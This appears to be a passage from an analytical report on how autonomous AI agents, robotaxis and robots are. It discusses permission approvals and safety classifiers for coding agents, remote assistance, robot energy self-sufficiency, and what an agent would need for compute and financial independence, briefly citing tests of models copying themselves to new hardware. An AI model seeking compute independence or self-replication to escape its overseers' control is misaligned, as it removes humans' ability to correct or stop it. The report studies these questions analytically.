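Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. It cited three pieces of evidence. The longest turns grew smoothly, without the jumps at each new model release that one would expect if ability alone set their length. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's tests, but the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

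The last comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. An agent that finished a five-hour human task in 40 minutes would show no overhang. The horizon also assumes a 50% success rate, and a user who supervises because half of such tasks fail isn't wasting the agent's ability. The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence, since more latitude coincided with better results, but they don't show how much more latitude the staff could have given. An overhang in early 2026 therefore seems likely, but nobody has measured its size.

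Running time is a poor proxy for autonomy for other reasons too. A faster model, or an agent that divides the work among subagents, finishes the same work in a shorter turn. A stuck agent runs longer without achieving anything. In 17% of the cases where people interrupted Claude Code, it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Daily totals are even harder to interpret. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. These totals add up the times of agents running in parallel and include pauses of up to 30 minutes, so an agent waiting for its user may count as active.

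The number of agents each person runs may be a better indication of how much attention each agent gets. During one week, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at least once, and nobody can read every command from five agents. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at once. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no usage limits, so other workplaces may not reach similar numbers soon. But people elsewhere were also delegating larger tasks. The share of personal-account users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, to about a quarter.

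A third approach is to count how many decisions people make and how many the AI makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per user instruction. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the details.

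An instruction from an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice, perhaps because experts can specify more work at once. The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and presumably have the least supervision.

### From human approval to automatic checks

By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were accepting 97% of permission requests but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

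People could read every permission request and still approve most of them, since most are for routine, harmless commands. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused the request. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

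Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A separate automatic classifier checks each action before it runs. It allows safe actions and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

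There are two reasons to discount the experiment. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a product that becomes more useful when it runs for longer. It found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

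Independent evidence also suggests that people approve actions carelessly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the rest, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample did not represent developers in general.

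Whether auto mode makes an agent more autonomous depends on whether the classifier counts as part of the system. The agent and classifier together act with far less human approval than before, but the agent itself has less latitude than it had under a user who approved everything, because the classifier is stricter. Some human supervision now happens through the classifier's rules, which Anthropic writes and its customers can add to.

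Users would probably give more reliable agents more autonomy, but they want more than reliability. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or effects that people can undo. Willingness to grant autonomy also varied much more between developers than between activities for the same developer, so an agent's autonomy may depend more on who is using it than on what it is doing.

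### More powerful tools do not mean less supervision

Latitude also differs from what an agent has the means to do. In *How are AI agents used?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perceiving (such as searching the web), reasoning about data, and acting (such as editing a file or sending money).

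Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for about a quarter of the tools, and could not see whether any agent called a downloaded tool.

Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. These figures therefore don't show that agents are escaping supervision. An agent with a payment tool may need approval for every transfer, while one that can only read files may run overnight without supervision. The growth in action tools does change how much harm an unsupervised agent could do.

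### What robotaxi help centres do

A driverless car cannot wait for a person's permission to brake, so robotaxi companies and other operators of driverless vehicles use remote assistance instead of having a person approve each action. In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff give information or advice when a truck requests it, for example at an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck.

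Waymo, which had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities at the time, described the process in the most detail. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote staff and keeps driving while it waits. An employee looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The car checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may reject it. The employee may next help a different car. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

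The companies' letters describe quite different powers for remote staff:

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and assess a scene or suggest a path when a car asks |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which nobody had done outside training |
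| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Each week, its cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide at most 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride. That is too little time to drive the cars remotely or watch each one throughout its journey.

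The staffing figures don't show how often the cars need help, because two minutes is enough for several short exchanges per ride, but the true number might be close to zero. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo wrote that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially, and that the raw number is a poor measure of the cars' performance, partly because most requests never need an answer. That objection is fair, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, a figure the senator had requested and that would largely avoid the problem.

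These figures may have changed since. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

### Whether a help centre counts as supervision

No human supervises a Waymo car's driving or watches the road for it. Remote staff could not react in time to prevent a collision. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the US centres, or 250 milliseconds for the centres in the Philippines, and the employee then needs time to understand the scene. If the connection fails, the car can keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

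However, a car that stops at the roadside has not completed its passenger's journey. Markey's office argues that if a car is designed to stop when it cannot reach remote staff in time, it must depend on them in difficult situations. This argument is stronger as evidence that cars need remote staff to finish journeys than that they need them to avoid crashes. According to Zoox's letter, the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This supports the argument, because Zoox would have less reason to do so if its cars rarely needed help.

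Aurora compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A driver who phones a dispatcher about a closed road is not being supervised, so having a help line does not by itself make a vehicle supervised. But most drivers could find a way around the closure without calling, and it is unclear how often a driverless truck could. A truck that could not would depend on the dispatcher for an ability it lacks, and would fail the first test of full autonomy, acting without help, more clearly than the second.

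Some remote assistance is supervision in the ordinary sense. When a May Mobility employee approves a manoeuvre outside the car's usual limits, it is closely similar to granting a coding agent's request for permission. Tesla's staff stand ready to take over, though they can do so only at low speed and rarely do.

Remote staff can also lead a car into a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This incident shows that the car's ability to reject advice is not a complete safeguard, though one case can't establish how often such mistakes happen.

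A driverless car can therefore drive without supervision while the taxi service still depends on staff in a help centre. Closing the centre for a day and counting the rides that stopped short of their destination would measure this dependence directly. The companies could probably make a good estimate from their own logs, which they have so far kept private.

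## How robots obtain and manage energy

The third test of full autonomy is whether a system keeps itself supplied, which for a robot mainly means energy. Some robots run for months or years without refuelling because they collect sunlight or carry a very long-lasting energy store. Robots powered by food have run for a week or two in the laboratory, on so little power that one took about 11 days to travel two metres.

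### Four degrees of energy autonomy

Robots differ in how much of the work of getting energy they do themselves. Four degrees cover most of the range:

1. The robot carries a store. People fill it, and once it is empty the robot stops until they fill it again. A toy car with disposable batteries works this way.
2. The robot returns to a charger. It detects that its charge is low, travels to a station that people built, and recharges there. Many robot vacuum cleaners do this.
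3. The robot harvests energy from its surroundings, usually sunlight. Nobody has to build or run a station for it.
4. The robot finds and processes fuel. Like an animal, it has to locate food, collect it, extract energy from it and get rid of the waste.

A robot with a higher degree of autonomy does more for itself but may not run for longer, since a robot with a large enough energy store can outlast one that forages. A higher degree also does not always require more skill. *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (Wawerla, 2010) gives the example of a solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer, which is trivially self-sufficient because the sun never sets and the robot has nothing to decide.

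### The viability condition

The same accounts apply at every degree. If E(t) is the energy a robot has stored at time t, then

dE/dt = P_in − P_out, with E(t) ≥ E_min at all times

where P_in is the power coming in, P_out is the power the robot uses, and E_min is the lethal limit, below which it can no longer recover by itself.

Over a long period, a robot must take in at least as much energy as it uses. It must also store enough to last through any period when it uses more than it collects. Suppose a robot uses 10 watts continuously and collects 30 watts for 12 hours a day. It takes in 360 watt-hours a day and uses only 240. But it uses 120 watt-hours each night, so with a 100 watt-hour battery it would stop before dawn.

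Energy is one of several quantities that a robot must keep within safe limits. Wawerla describes how the biologist David McFarland and his colleagues represented an animal's vital quantities, such as energy, water and temperature, as the axes of a space. The safe values form a region inside a "lethal hull", and the animal or robot has to act so that it stays in that region.

For a robot that depends on a charger, the practical limit is higher than E_min and changes as the robot moves. If the trip to the charger takes 85 seconds and driving uses 30 watts, the robot needs 2,550 joules more than E_min when it sets off. A robot can't safely discover this limit by trial and error because, as Wawerla points out, one mistake may leave it without energy for good. In a laboratory somebody would carry it to the charger, so whether it recovers from such a mistake depends partly on whether anyone is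 nearby to help.

### The cycle of work, search and refuelling

In 1997 McFarland and Emmet Spier described the life of a self-sufficient robot as a repeating cycle of working, finding fuel and refueling. In the simplest case that Wawerla reports, the robot manages two quantities, its energy and the money it earns for its owner. Its energy falls while it works and while it searches for a charger, but it earns money only while it works. When it recharges, its energy rises, and its earnings fall if it has to pay.

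The robot doesn't have to end each cycle in exactly the state it started in, and a profitable robot will end with more money. But if it ends every cycle with a little less energy, it will eventually reach the lethal limit. Wawerla objects that the cycle leaves out the trip from the charger back to work, when the robot is neither earning nor refuelling. This omission matters in practice because each visit to a distant charger requires two trips.

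McFarland and Spier gave real robots a simple rule for choosing between work and fuel. The robot multiplied its need for each by the strength of the cue for it, meaning how strongly its sensors detected an opportunity nearby, and pursued the one with the larger product. When no charger was in view, the cue for energy was zero, so the product was also zero and the robot would never look for a charger, however low its battery. Spier fixed this by adding a small constant cue, which represented an assumption that there was a charger somewhere.

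Luc Steels designed an artificial ecosystem for robots in Brussels. Energy flowed into an arena at a constant rate, and boxes with lamps on top drew on the same supply as the robots. The robots' work was to bump into the boxes, which could reduce the boxes' consumption for a while and leave more energy for the robots. The robots were at the second degree of energy autonomy, and people provided their chargers and power supply.

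### Why a fixed recharging threshold wastes time

The standard method is to send a robot to the charger whenever its battery falls below a fixed threshold, such as 20%. This is easy to program but often inefficient. A threshold high enough to be safe when the robot is far from the charger makes it recharge earlier than it needs to when it is close. A robot that passes the charger with its battery just above the threshold will also drive on and have to come back.

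Wawerla tested the alternatives in simulation. A robot had to visit a series of sites as quickly as possible. It could recharge at one station, or stop anywhere and recharge more slowly from solar cells. The first version used a fixed charge threshold, set high enough for the robot to reach the charger from the farthest site. The second adjusted the threshold at each site by checking whether the robot could reach the next site and get from there to the charger. The third used a rule from research on how animals forage. It calculated how much energy per second the robot would gain by recharging on each trip that its remaining charge allowed, and sent the robot to the charger only if the current trip offered the highest rate.

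In one example with five sites, the fixed threshold sent the robot to the charger between every pair of sites, and the tour took 6,955 seconds. The tour took 5,742 seconds with the adjustable threshold and 4,544 with the foraging rule. The best possible plan, which Wawerla found by checking every option, took 4,446. On tours of 1,000 sites, which have too many possible plans to check, the foraging rule did 14% better than the adjustable threshold and 55% better than the fixed one.

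The 55% gap is partly due to the fixed threshold, which Wawerla set very conservatively. A better value would have narrowed the gap, but no single value suits both near and distant sites. The foraging rule also still outperformed the threshold when the robot's estimates of its driving costs were wrong by up to 70%.

Recharging fully at each visit, as robots usually do, can also be a mistake. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, considered work that loses value the later it is done, so charging lowers its value by delaying it. Their simulated robot needed about 84 minutes to fill its battery, and the value of its work halved roughly every 38 minutes. The model's best charging time was only about 20 minutes per visit when the robot had to keep returning to work, and about 48 minutes when it had a single job to do. The simulation results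 matched the model to within 4%.

Once at work, the robot should normally continue until it has just enough energy to return to the charger, since stopping earlier only delays valuable work. But for very urgent work, Wawerla and Vaughan found that the robot should use all its energy and strand itself. In their set-up, this was the better strategy when the value of the work halved more often than about every five and a half minutes. They suggest rescue missions as a possible example. Such a robot violates the viability condition on purpose, because its owner cares about the work and not about how long the robot lasts.

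### How a microbial fuel cell makes current from food

The fourth degree of energy autonomy requires a robot to digest food, and the best-known robots that do this use microbial fuel cells. Living cells get energy by stripping electrons from food and passing them along a chain of molecules. In people, the electrons end up on oxygen, but the bacteria in a microbial fuel cell live without oxygen and pass some of their electrons to an electrode instead.

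The cell has two compartments with a thin membrane between them. In the first, bacteria in liquid break down the food, which releases electrons and protons. The electrons enter an electrode called the anode, flow through a wire that runs the robot's circuits, and arrive at a second electrode, the cathode. The protons cross the membrane. At the cathode, protons and electrons combine with oxygen from the air to form water:

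O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻ → 2H₂O

The current lasts as long as the bacteria have food and the cathode has oxygen and moisture. The bacteria use most of the energy for their own upkeep, and only a small part reaches the wire.

Getting electrons out of the bacteria was a difficult step. In *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, Ieropoulos and colleagues describe three generations of fuel cells. In the first, a chemical called a mediator carries electrons from the bacteria to the anode, but people have to add it by hand and replace it after three or four weeks. In the second, the bacteria produce their own mediator, sulphide, which also builds up while the cell is idle, storing some energy. The third uses *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, a bacterium that attaches to the anode and passes electrons to it directly. These bacteria stay in place when fresh liquid flows through, which suits a robot that needs a continual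 supply of food.

All three produced very little power. A single 50-millilitre cell of the first generation gave some tens of microwatts, or millionths of a watt.

### The EcoBots

The EcoBot team's first attempt at a robot with a metabolism, SlugBot, was meant to live on slugs. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, SlugBot failed, and the team might have abandoned the project if one member had not read a paper about microbial fuel cells. The team then built EcoBot-I, which ran on sugar. It was the second robot to use a microbial fuel cell and the first to do so without batteries.

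EcoBot-II, the robot that ran on dead flies, used bacteria from sewage sludge in eight fuel cells. In endurance tests, Ieropoulos and colleagues left the robot in an open arena until it stopped. On eight flies, it ran for 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about two metres.

EcoBot-II needed a lot of human help. People put in the flies, cultured the bacteria, and drained leftover energy from the cells for about a day so that only the flies would power the robot. They also moistened the cathodes with artificial seawater once a day for the first five days, until the cells made enough water to keep themselves wet. EcoBot-II processed its fuel but did not find it. The team suggested adding a pheromone trap that would attract flies without using electricity.

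EcoBot-III came closer to feeding itself. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) describe in *EcoBot-III* how the robot collected food and water from its environment, digested the food and expelled the waste. It had 48 small cells in two tiers. Edwards (2010) adds that a tray under the cells caught the overflow and returned it to the vessel that took in the food. The robot ran on sludge for seven days before it needed human help, because of a mechanical failure it could not repair rather than a lack of food.

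However, EcoBot-III fed from a dispenser that people had filled with partly processed sewage, and moving to that dispenser isn't so different from finding a charging station. The real advance was that the robot turned raw material into electricity and disposed of the remains without anyone handling its cells. Under the definition of the fourth degree, it met the requirement for processing raw material but only barely met the one for finding it.

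Later work focused on robots surrounded by their food. In *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016) designed a soft mouth and an artificial stomach that could let a robot feed on organic matter in water. The mouth helped them connect several fuel-cell stomachs in series, which had been hard to do underwater. They presented the design as a demonstration of potential. The mouth and stomach are still only parts of a foraging robot.

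### Why a robot with little power has to wait

EcoBot-II moved in short bursts because its cells could not power its motors continuously. Ieropoulos and colleagues call this "pulsed behaviour". The waiting time between bursts is the energy the action costs divided by the power available:

waiting time = energy per action ÷ power

With illustrative figures of 400 microwatts from the cells and 0.34 joules for each burst of moving, sensing and transmitting, the robot must wait 0.34 ÷ 0.0004 = 850 seconds, or about 14 minutes, to collect enough energy for a burst. This matches EcoBot-II's average interval between moves. A burst lasting two and a half seconds would use about 136 milliwatts, 340 times what the cells supply.

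This calculation leaves out any power the robot uses while it waits. If its electronics drew 100 microwatts, only 300 would be left for charging and the wait would rise to about 19 minutes. If they drew all 400, it would never move again. A robot like this has barely enough power for simple computation, let alone a modern AI model. At 400 microwatts, it would collect about 415 joules in 12 days, roughly 4% of the energy in an ordinary AA battery.

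Digestion therefore seems impractical as a power source for anything but very slow sensors. In its favour, Ieropoulos argues, according to The Engineer, that plants live on sunlight and stay still, while animals that move have to eat. But the solar-powered rover Opportunity drove about 45 kilometres on Mars between 2004 and 2018.

### Battery swaps, solar aircraft and battery-free robots

Recent factory robots have improved on the second degree. The Walker S2, a humanoid robot that the Chinese company UBTECH introduced in 2025, changes its own batteries. UBTECH says a swap takes less than three minutes and advertises round-the-clock operation. The robot runs on two batteries together, so it can stay on while it replaces one. It also detects when its charge is low and gets a replacement by itself, as Price (2025) reports in *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously*.

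The robot can walk for two hours or stand for four, and its batteries recharge in 90 minutes, according to *Chinese company UBTECH launches first humanoid robot that changes its own battery*, a secondhand report that cites Live Science. If those figures are right, a robot that walked continuously would spend about 2% of its time swapping batteries, and one spare set would finish recharging before the robot needed it. Carrying loads would shorten the walking time.

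MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, agrees that battery swapping lets the Walker S2 work almost continuously. It also reports that Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy some for aircraft assembly, says the project is in an "early concept testing phase". The robot can therefore have continuous power without yet doing useful work continuously. Its energy autonomy also remains at the second degree, because its swapping station, like any automatic charging base, still depends on people.

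Solar aircraft can recharge without a station. In 2025 Zephyr, an uncrewed aircraft from the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, stayed in the stratosphere for 67 days. It flies on sunlight during the day while charging its batteries, then flies on the batteries at night, so it meets the viability condition only if they last until sunrise. Operators on the ground still direct the flight.

Very small robots can harvest energy without a battery. MilliMobile, which engineers at the University of Washington presented in 2023, is about the size of a penny and runs on light or radio waves. It stores a little charge in a capacitor, uses it for a small movement and then recharges, much as EcoBot-II did. It can cover about ten metres in an hour under a cloudy sky, compared with EcoBot-II's eight centimetres.

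A robot that harvests energy from its surroundings depends on the weather instead of on people. The Mars rover Opportunity's mission ended after a dust storm blocked its sunlight in 2018, with nobody there to clean its panels or recharge it.

### The Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, avoids this risk by carrying its own source of power. According to NASA's *Power*, the rover carries 4.8 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. The plutonium gives off heat as it decays, and a generator turns some of the heat into electricity. The generator produced about 110 watts at the start of the mission, and its output falls by a few percent a year. NASA expects it to work for at least 14 years, regardless of the season or the amount of dust.

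Perseverance's science instruments can push the rover's demand to 900 watts, more than its generator can supply, so two rechargeable batteries cover the difference. An hour at 900 watts uses as much energy as the generator produces in about eight hours. Like the illustrative EcoBot, Perseverance therefore has to store energy between bursts of activity, though it has some 275,000 times as much power.

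Perseverance ranks lowest on the four degrees, because people loaded its plutonium before launch and the rover cannot add more. Yet it has run without refuelling for longer than any other robot discussed here except Opportunity. In October 2026 its project manager said in Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026) that the power system had many years of useful energy left. The rover passes the third test for the length of its mission, but not indefinitely. It does so without making any decisions about finding energy, because nothing it does can change the plutonium's output.

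People on Earth mostly decide where the rover goes. Engineers plan each day's activities, and according to NASA (2026), human planners have drawn the routes of its Mars rovers for 28 years as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A signal can take about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer the rover live. Its own software looks up to 15 metres ahead, picks a path around obstacles and steers between the waypoints, avoiding any areas that the operators have marked as off limits. NASA says that the rover has driven more than 90% of its distance this way, though that figure measures steering rather than the choice of destination.

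On 8 and 10 December 2025, an AI model planned the rover's waypoints for the first time. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers gave Claude their accumulated driving data and images from orbit. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own plan and revised it. The engineers then checked the commands in a simulation with more than 500,000 variables and made only minor changes. For example, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen clearly showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

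These drives needed less human planning, but they did not make the rover itself more autonomous, because it still received its waypoints from Earth and people still approved them. An onboard planner would have given the rover more computational autonomy, even if it had planned worse routes.

Some later changes let the rover do more for itself. On 11 October 2026 it passed 45.22 kilometres, a record for driving on another world. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026) explains that the rover can now find its own position at the end of a drive by comparing its view of the ground with images from orbit, so it can travel farther without human help. The team still sets the limits. It raised the maximum permitted tilt to 24 degrees after thousands of simulations, and is exploring using generative AI to guide the rover's navigation software over longer routes.

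Wawerla noticed the same split in the earlier solar-powered rovers, which supplied their own energy but moved only when mission control told them to. He argues that a robot must supply its own energy to be highly autonomous, because whoever refuels it can control it. This is right about control in the long run, but a system can make complex decisions for as long as its supplier leaves the power on. Claude, for example, planned two drives on Mars while depending completely on electricity and computers that people provided on Earth.

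## The electricity, chips and money that software agents depend on

A software agent runs only as long as a chain of companies and people keeps supplying it. It therefore does worse on the third test of full autonomy, keeping itself supplied, than a robot vacuum cleaner, which can drive itself to its charger. But an agent might be able to pay its suppliers. Since 2025, a few companies have put AI models in charge of small businesses, and the results allow a rough estimate of whether an agent could cover its own costs.

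### The suppliers behind one request

Suppose the owner of the online shop that charges some customers twice asks a coding agent to find the fault. The scaffold runs on her laptop. At each step, it sends the record of the task over the internet to a company that hosts the model, and receives the next action. A job of 200 steps takes about 200 requests, and each one needs every supplier to be working.

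The host first checks the owner's account. The owner can close it or cap her spending, her bank can decline the card, and the host can suspend her for breaking its terms. Any of these stops the agent at its next request.

A developer can also withdraw the model itself. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* warns that this may happen on 60 days' notice. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. Newer models come with longer assurances of availability. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer that model through their clouds, which protects customers if one host fails but not if the developer withdraws the model everywhere.

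A government can force a company to withdraw an AI model without notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It disagreed with the decision and was working to restore access. Its other models stayed available, so an agent that could switch models could have kept working.

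The owner's request next reaches a server, which often belongs to a cloud company rather than the model's developer. The cloud company can switch the server off or end the contract. Most of the computation happens on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A chipmaker cannot easily take back chips it has sold, but it can refuse to sell more, and governments can forbid exports. Such restrictions take effect slowly, because existing chips run until they fail or become too expensive to keep. They are also less effective where there is a second supplier. AI Central reports that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's.

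A utility supplies a data centre's electricity, and can cut it during a shortage or if nobody pays the bill. Data centres usually have backup batteries and diesel generators, but somebody has to deliver the diesel. Technicians replace broken fans, drives and GPUs. If they all stopped work, most servers would probably still be running the next morning, but the data centre would lose capacity over the following months.

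These failures don't have to destroy the agent's work, because the scaffold keeps the record of the task on the owner's laptop and can send it to another company's model. This makes any one host easier to replace, but every replacement needs the same kinds of chips, electricity and staff.

### Three ways to run a model

The shop owner's agent has no compute independence, because it rents its model through a provider and others can withdraw the hardware it runs on. It would depend on fewer suppliers if it ran a downloadable model on rented servers, or a small model on a device such as a phone or robot.

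Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models. The best ones are a few months behind the best closed models, which are available only through providers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

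The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026.

Running such a model takes a lot of memory. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reports that the files of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, take up about 1.56 terabytes. One widely used program for running models requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for K3, and Mozilla's own configuration lists 64 or more chips. Mozilla describes the result as open but "not runnable by most who hold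 it". On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. The lag of a few months therefore applies only to users who can afford several very expensive chips.

An agent running an open-weight model on rented servers still depends on a server company but has more ways to replace that company. Neither the developer nor a government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If one server company cuts off the owner, she can copy the files to another. But she also takes on work that the host used to do, which Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists as infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and legal compliance. The agent then depends more on her and less on the host, unless it can do this work itself.

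A model that runs on a phone or robot needs no server. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, as its name indicates. At half a byte each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what Kimi K3 needs. A robot could carry a computer with that much memory. Most phones could not spare it, because the operating system and other apps need memory too, so a phone would normally run a model with only a few billion weights.

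Small models are weaker, but by less than the difference in size might suggest. In a coding test published in September by the web-programming project Ruby on Rails (2026), the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 76%, compared with 90% for Kimi K3 and 92% for the best hosted models. It beat one hosted model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 70%. Each model tried each task only three times, so small differences in score mean little, and one coding test doesn't show how a small model would handle a long and messy job.

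| How the agent runs its model | Example | Memory for the weights | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented through a provider | Claude Fable 5.2 | None of its own | Developer, host, government |
| Open weights on rented servers | Kimi K3 | About 1.56 terabytes | Server company, but others can replace it |
| Small model on a robot | Qwen3.8-27B | About 13.5 gigabytes | Whoever can reach the robot or its charger |

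Only the small model on the robot comes close to compute independence. Nobody can stop it remotely by closing an account, but the robot's owner can still delete the model or take out the battery. Researchers have also tested whether AI models could copy themselves to new hardware. An agent that could do this would not depend on any particular server, but it would still need a server to run on.

### How many solar panels a server needs

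A server could in principle leave the grid by getting its own solar panels. The area they need is

A = P / (η × G)

where P is the power the server draws, η is the share of sunlight that the panels turn into electricity, and G is the average sunlight on each square metre, counting nights and clouds. Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 10 kilowatts continuously. With panels that are 20% efficient and an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the area is 10,000 / (0.2 × 200) = 250 square metres, slightly less than a tennis court.

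That figure leaves out storage. If the panels produce almost nothing for 16 hours a day, batteries have to supply 160 kilowatt-hours, about as much as two or three electric cars hold. The figure is also based on average sunlight over a year. In a month with half that sunlight, the server would need 500 square metres of panels or have to shut down half the time. Cooling would take additional power.

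A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the server uses as much power as 100 people. The same panels could supply 100 watts from 2.5 square metres, but people need food, not electricity. At a typical yield of 3.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare, growing 100 watts' worth of food takes roughly 600 square metres, more than twice the area of the server's panels. Comparing power use alone also somewhat understates the server's efficiency, because it can answer many users at once while a body serves one person.

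Power is much less of an obstacle for a small model. If a robot's computer drew 50 watts, 1.25 square metres of solar panel would be enough on average, though the motors would need additional power. The server needs far more power than any mobile robot could collect. Running it would take about 90 generators like the one on the Perseverance rover.

Solar panels would also replace only one of the agent's suppliers, the electric utility. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server's electricity costs about $8,800 a year. If the server costs $400,000 and lasts five years, the hardware costs $80,000 a year. Most of the expense is chips, which the agent cannot make and will eventually have to replace.

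### The break-even condition

An agent that rents its model doesn't have to arrange for chips, electricity and technicians separately, because the price it pays per token covers them all. Money therefore does for a software agent what stored energy does for a robot. If M is the money that the agent can spend, then

dM/dt = income − computing costs − other costs, with M ≥ 0 at all times

Over a long period, an agent's income must at least cover computing and other costs, and the agent needs enough savings to get through the weeks when it loses money. In the first of the experiments, Claude ran a small shop. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, said that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. A real supplier might extend credit, which would lower this limit but not remove it.

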